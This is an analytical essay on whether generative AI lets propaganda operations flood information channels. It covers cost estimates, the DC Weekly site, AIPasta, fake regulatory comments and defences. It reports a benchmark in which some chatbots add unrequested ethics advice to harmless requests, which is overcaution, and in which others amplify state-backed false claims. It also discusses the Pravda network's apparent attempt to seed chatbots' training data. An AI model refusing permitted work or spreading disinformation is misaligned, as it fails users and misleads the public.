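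Most of the remaining cost is the wages of the people who check the posts. The cost of writing collapses only if nobody checks them. In 2023, Musser thought few operators would leave posts unchecked, except in campaigns meant to distract, where the quality of any single post hardly matters.

The 50c posts are the obvious case to try this on. The rumoured payment of 50 Chinese cents, which apparently nobody received, is about 8 US cents. Musser mistakes it for 50 US cents and says it closely matches his figure of 44 cents. If each post is 100 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one, 448 million posts come to 44.8 billion tokens.

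| Who writes the posts | Cost per post | Cost of 448 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, at the rumoured rate | 8 cents | $36 million |
| People, at the average for Russia | 44 cents | $197 million |
| A model, with people checking at Russian wages | 14.5 cents | $65 million |
| A model alone, at $60 per million tokens (GPT-4 in 2023) | 0.6 cents | $2.7 million |
| A model alone, at $2 per million tokens (GPT-3.5 in 2023) | 0.02 cents | $89,600 |
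| A model alone, at $1 per million tokens | 0.01 cents | $44,800 |

Using the lower total of 328 million posts would cut every figure by about a quarter. The exact price of tokens no longer matters much, because even a drop to 10 cents per million would save an operator only about another $40,000, which is trivial for a government.

The table covers only the text. An operator also needs accounts to post from, ways to put the posts in front of people, replacements for whatever the platform removes, and staff to run the operation. The Zhanggong leak contained roughly 150 posts a year for each known 50c account. At that rate, 448 million posts would need about three million accounts. If each account cost 10 cents a year to open and maintain, the total would be $300,000, almost seven times the cost of the text at $1 per million tokens.

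Musser also says that maintaining accounts often costs more than producing content. He cites a report that the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget was $10 million, about half of it in cash that probably went to wages. On those figures, even an AI system that replaced all 600 employees would only have halved the budget. Generative AI has made writing nearly free for anyone willing to post it without reading it first, but the cost of a whole operation has fallen by much less.

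### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until that September the site had copied articles almost word for word from a few outlets, mainly the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. On 20 September it began publishing reworded articles instead. One carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

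Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the 22,889 articles that the site published before and after the switch, from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as a more cautious baseline. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, and they don't know what the articles cost.

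This supports the argument less than it seems to. DC Weekly wrote hardly any of its own articles before the switch, and copying an article costs about as little as having GPT-3 reword it, so savings on writers can't explain the rise in output. AI may have helped the operators choose articles, since text left in by mistake shows that they had it score news stories for importance. It clearly gave them wording that a web search couldn't trace. They could also take stories from Fox News or translate them from Russian state media, and give them whatever slant they wanted.

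To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated entropy, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly over several topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost twice as high, though it is about 1.5 times. This measures the mix of topics within each article rather than the range across the site, so a site could publish 28 articles on 28 different topics and still score close to zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

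Their test of quality is more convincing. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever kind they read. So GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as ones other outlets had written for their own readers, and GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models.

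However, Wack and colleagues think DC Weekly published most of its articles to make a dozen or so invented stories look like they came from a real site, so it may not have been trying to flood anything. One of the invented stories, which claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, reached members of Congress.

### Many versions of one message

Another study titled *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of why people who do want volume use AI. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. Fact-checkers and journalists had expected many deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of candidates) but saw relatively few. Indian political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, partly for fear of being sued or losing their reputation.

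They valued AI for its efficiency. It let them work in languages they didn't speak, turn text into video, and reword one message in many ways. Researchers call this rewording AIPasta, after "copypasta", the older habit of pasting the same text everywhere. One influencer said that without variety in the captions, fact-checkers notice the spam and point out that somebody is paying for it. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake AIPasta than copypasta for a real consensus.

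This supports the idea that variety had been the expensive part. Indian operators used AI for the wording but still paid people to post the messages, because labour in India is cheap.

The evidence from Taiwan is less direct, because the researchers interviewed only people who were trying to counter propaganda. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the bursts of posts around major events to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through. Tang was well placed to see the bursts, but the interviews can't show how many real conversations the posts crowded out.

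### Swarms and borrowed accounts

Some researchers think AI will change what kinds of operation are possible as well as what they cost. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, later published in *Science*), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that work together, adapt as they go and imitate how people behave in a community. If such swarms worked, they would replace many of the staff who now run the accounts and decide what to say.

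So far this is a forecast. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, points out that the swarm paper contains no measurements, and Schroeder and colleagues write that the impact of swarms "is not predetermined". Olejnik had four small language models, running on ordinary consumer hardware, reply to 180 online debates in the voices of eight political characters, and reports that they stayed in character. One of the four models graded all the replies, and no human judged them. The test shows that an operator can produce consistent political text without a company watching, but not that a group of such characters could pass for a community.

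"Cyborg propaganda" is closer to existing practice. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Puppets or partners?* for campaigns in which real people post AI-written messages from their own accounts. An organiser chooses the message, AI words it differently for each supporter, and the supporter only has to approve it. This would reduce the largest cost missing from the table, because the accounts are genuine and platforms have less reason to remove them.

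Kunst and colleagues call their paper a conceptual contribution, but say the system it describes "is not hypothetical". They cite press reports that a platform called LogiVote, which writes a different comment for each user to post, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, that describe campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. This is good evidence that companies sell such tools and political groups buy them. But the Hong Kong campaign is weak evidence about generative AI, because few people had access to a capable text generator in 2020. The paper's larger claim, that these tools turn politics into a battle of algorithmic campaigns, is a prediction.

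### Will current models write it?

AI companies could keep flooding expensive by training their models to refuse to help. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models from eight companies to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse 9% of the time, compared with 45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 64% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 91% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. Mistral's three models made the claim worse in more than 60% of their answers, often by inventing details. Model size didn't explain the differences. All the requests were in English, and the benchmark didn't test whether the posts would influence anyone.

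An operator needs only one model that complies with the request and writes well enough, so the most compliant models matter more than the average. Musser had calculated a similar limit on what companies can achieve by monitoring for misuse and blocking offenders. If a propagandist can download a free model that works 90% as well as a company's model, even the best monitoring by the company adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

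Refusals matter even less for a flood meant to distract, which needn't contain any harmful claims. As a control, Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Every model complied at least 70% of the time, and most more than 90%. Claude Haiku was among the lowest, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. Posts praising revolutionary martyrs, like those from Zhanggong, are much closer to these harmless requests than to the claims in the main test.

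## Whether cheap content drowns out true information

The best-known objection to the worry about AI and flooding starts from the fact that most of what people post online finds almost no readers. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so a larger supply should change little. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, even though false stories are free and easy to find and good journalism is often behind a paywall. A small group sees most of it. In one study they cite, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sites during the 2016 American election. People who seek out such stories tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they can already find more than they can read.

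*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that attention is the main limit on flooding, because a post has no effect until somebody sees it. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and as long as those sources don't misuse AI, posts from unknown accounts should cause little confusion. The paper also cites an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on political knowledge. If the ads had been crowding out information, people who stopped seeing them should have known more, unless the ads taught them about as much as they displaced.

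Attention is scarce, which makes Wu worry about flooding but reassures Simon and Altay. Both views can be right, depending on who decides what gets attention. Readers who choose their own sources mostly don't see unwanted material. But people who searched Twitter for "Beijing" in November 2022 got pages of escort ads they didn't want. Simon and Altay's objection is strong against the idea that more lies will produce more believers, but weaker against distraction and dilution, which can work even if nobody believes the lies.

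Simon and Altay accept that flooding is a concern when people are unsure whom to trust and have little control over what they see, and that AI content could matter more in a data void (a search topic with so little reliable material that a few pages can dominate the results). Their evidence comes mainly from democracies with a competitive press, and much of it concerns the 2024 elections, when operators were still learning to use the tools. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against assuming that the calm of 2024 will last.

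### What recent operations reached

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations that had used ChatGPT. One originated in Iran. Its operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They did better with articles, which they polished with ChatGPT and pitched to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper printed a column by one of the invented writers, "Ervin B. Hoskins".

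OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far such operations spread, from 1 to 6. The comments scored 2 and the articles 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). So six or seven articles a month, placed where readers already were, spread further than the bulk comments.

The other operation was Russian and scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The operators reported that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from a fake education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories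 appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the operators use its models to write campaign material. They mainly used the models to write reports to a superior.

Neither success came from volume. OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 operations it has exposed over two and a half years, where those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This supports the view that distribution is the bottleneck, but it also shows that trusted sources can be exploited, since the operators got through by fooling editors. A respectable front doesn't always work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another Russian false think tank, most of whose posts got few views.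 OpenAI can only report on operations that used its models and that it caught, so its sample may leave out more careful operators.

Posting in volume has done little to spread content in the cases OpenAI has measured. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers Newstop Africa, a fake news brand with an AI newsreader. It had 172 followers on X and about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), published before the American midterm elections that November, described a Chinese campaign against building data centres in the United States and found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. Because that campaign was about data centres, it is weak evidence about the midterms.

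The conflict with Iran is harder to reconcile with the demand-side objection. Quelle and colleagues write that Iranian state actors flooded social media in 2025 and 2026 with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated the country's military strength. That establishes production but not reach. The best figure for reach comes from the earlier round of fighting, in June 2025, when BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. People clearly saw these fakes, though view counts don't show how many distinct people did, and nobody measured whether viewers missed real reports.

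Three videos are too few to count as a flood, but cheap production may still have made a hit more likely. Nobody can reliably predict which video will spread, so an operator who can afford to make a thousand has more chances of success than one who can afford ten. The number of videos would then matter even though people ignore nearly all of them. How much it matters depends on how quickly platforms learn to recognise that the unsuccessful videos come from the same source.

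### Where somebody has to read everything

A social network can use ranking to hide an unpopular post without anyone spending time on it. Employers with many applications and regulators that have promised to consider every comment can't do this as easily, so even bad submissions take up their time.

*AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, collects evidence on 50 such channels, from job applications to tips for journalists. Narayanan uses "frictions" to mean the effort of writing, while Roberts uses it for a kind of censorship. That effort used to work as a filter, because few people would write a long, specific letter about something they didn't care about.

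The best evidence in the collection comes from Cui, Dias and Ye, who studied 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%, which implies a starting rate of about 7%. But the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether it earned a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead. This comes close to directly measuring how information is lost when text becomes easy to produce, though no applicant set out to drown out the others. It also suggests that the harm falls on keen newcomers, who have no work history to show.

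Public comments on regulation are the clearest political case, and the largest known flood of them came before generative AI. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality plan were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to produce 8.5 million of them, about 49 cents each. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software and invented names to submit 7.7 million. The data scientist Jeff Kao found that 1.3 million comments were versions of one letter, with phrases swapped for synonyms to make them look different. The Commission repealed the rules in a 3–2 party-line vote, which the fake comments probably didn't decide.

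A newer case may have come closer to changing a decision. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. An agenda item usually gets a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 opposing this plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools. The board rejected the plan 7–5, so two switched votes would have reversed the result. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

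The evidence is weaker than that headline implies. The district asked a small sample of the senders whether they had sent the comments. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments in their names. Even if those five were typical, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people, who also said they hadn't sent anything. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them, and nobody outside the campaign knows what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people, in which case a response rate of about 4% would account for all the comments.

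The board had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, and many of the 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

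An official who needs two minutes per comment would take about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read 20,000 comments. An AI model could write them all for about $6, assuming 300 tokens per comment and $1 per million tokens. Another model could read, group and summarise them for about the same price, but it couldn't tell from the text whether the people named on the comments had sent them. To find out, the district had to ask people, and hardly anyone answered.

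### Floods aimed at machines

Some floods may be meant for software to read. The Moscow-based Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the network does no reporting of its own and republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, so most of its content is copied rather than generated. The network has few human readers. NewsGuard cited an estimate of 955 visitors a month for the main English-language site. Some researchers concluded that the network's purpose is to get Russian claims into AI training data and chatbots' answers.

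In March 2025 NewsGuard tested this by asking ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, phrasing each question in three ways. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles. But in a third of the questions, NewsGuard posed as a user who wanted help spreading the falsehood. A chatbot that helps such a user is complying with a request, so its answer doesn't show that the network has misled it.

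Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. Of their 416 answers from four chatbots, only 5% repeated Russian disinformation, and 8% cited the network's sites. Most of the answers that cited them warned that the claim was doubtful. The citations mostly appeared when a question had little reliable coverage, so the researchers attribute them to data voids rather than deliberate manipulation of the models.

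These explanations are more compatible than they sound. Publishing 66 articles per site per day lets a network cover more subjects, so it is more likely to have a page on an obscure claim when no reliable outlet does. Such a page fills a gap without displacing true information. Where reliable outlets have covered the subject, the extra millions of pages seem to have little effect.

Two later audits had mixed results. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. That October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that four chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 18% of their answers about the war in Ukraine. The share was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions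 that asked for pro-Russian material. This fits the demand-side objection, which predicts that users who look for propaganda will get more of it. The models in all these audits are now old.

Cheap content can also reach language models through training, where volume may matter more. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, which found that state control of the media affects language models through their training text. Models rate governments more favourably when users ask in the national language of a country with tighter media control. This is evidence about large state media systems, which can shape a language's whole supply of text, whereas a network like Pravda has to compete with everything else written in English.

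### Does knowing about fakes make people doubt the truth?

A flood could also do harm by teaching people that anything might be fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that general warnings about deepfakes made American participants more likely to think that real political videos were fake, without making them better at spotting manipulated ones.

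General suspicion doesn't protect people much either. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. A specific correction afterwards did reduce the article's influence.

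People who come to doubt the news may still read more of it. In a field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Campante and colleagues (2025) showed some readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers then rated the news, including the newspaper itself, as less trustworthy by 0.1 standard deviations, a small drop that would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. But their daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% in the short term, and five months later they were slightly more likely to still be subscribers than other readers in the experiment.

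So people can trust the news a little less and rely more on the outlet they trust most. This fits Simon and Altay's suggestion that AI content may raise the value of authentic content. But people need to have an outlet they trust. The readers in this experiment had already chosen a respected newspaper, while people whose only large outlets are state-owned may respond to doubt by giving up on the news, as Tufekci fears.

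### Who pays for the defences

Ranking is the easiest defence because a platform can hide a flood of content without removing it. Favouring established accounts would have weakened most of the operations above. But it would also hide posts from unknown witnesses, and some of the most valuable reports come from people with no following.

Filters have to cope with variety as well as volume. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme. Staff could manage only because software grouped the copies, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). A million different images would have been much harder to handle. The 43 online safety experts in the paper's workshops generally expected AI to help attackers outpace defences at first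 and to strengthen defences later. Email gives some support to the optimistic part of that forecast. Narayanan's collection cites a finding that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, yet email remains usable.

A good filter can still silence many people. Suppose a filter had caught 95% of the 18 million fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission and wrongly rejected 2% of the 4 million genuine ones. It would have thrown out 80,000 genuine comments and let through 900,000 fake ones, which would have made up nearly a fifth of what remained.

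Provenance labels record where an image or video came from and how it was edited. They can help a newsroom confirm that a photograph is real. They do little for plain text, which people can copy without the record, and a missing label doesn't prove that something is fake. Someone filming the police may also have good reason to leave no record. Labelling AI content may not help much either. In the experiments on the misleading article, a disclaimer made no difference.

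In both comment cases, nobody knew who had sent what, and identity checks address that weakness. But American federal agencies must let anyone comment, including anonymously, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government explains. Ending anonymous comments would harm whistleblowers, undocumented migrants and employees of the companies under discussion the most. Identity checks also don't stop real people from posting messages that an organiser's AI wrote for them.

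Limits and fees restore some of the effort that AI removed. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories alongside 700 genuine ones. The closure also shut out genuine writers until the magazine reopened the next month. A fee of 10 cents per comment would have cost the college student $770,000. The broadband campaign was already paying 49 cents per comment and might well have paid 59, but the fee would have kept away some people with something real to say.
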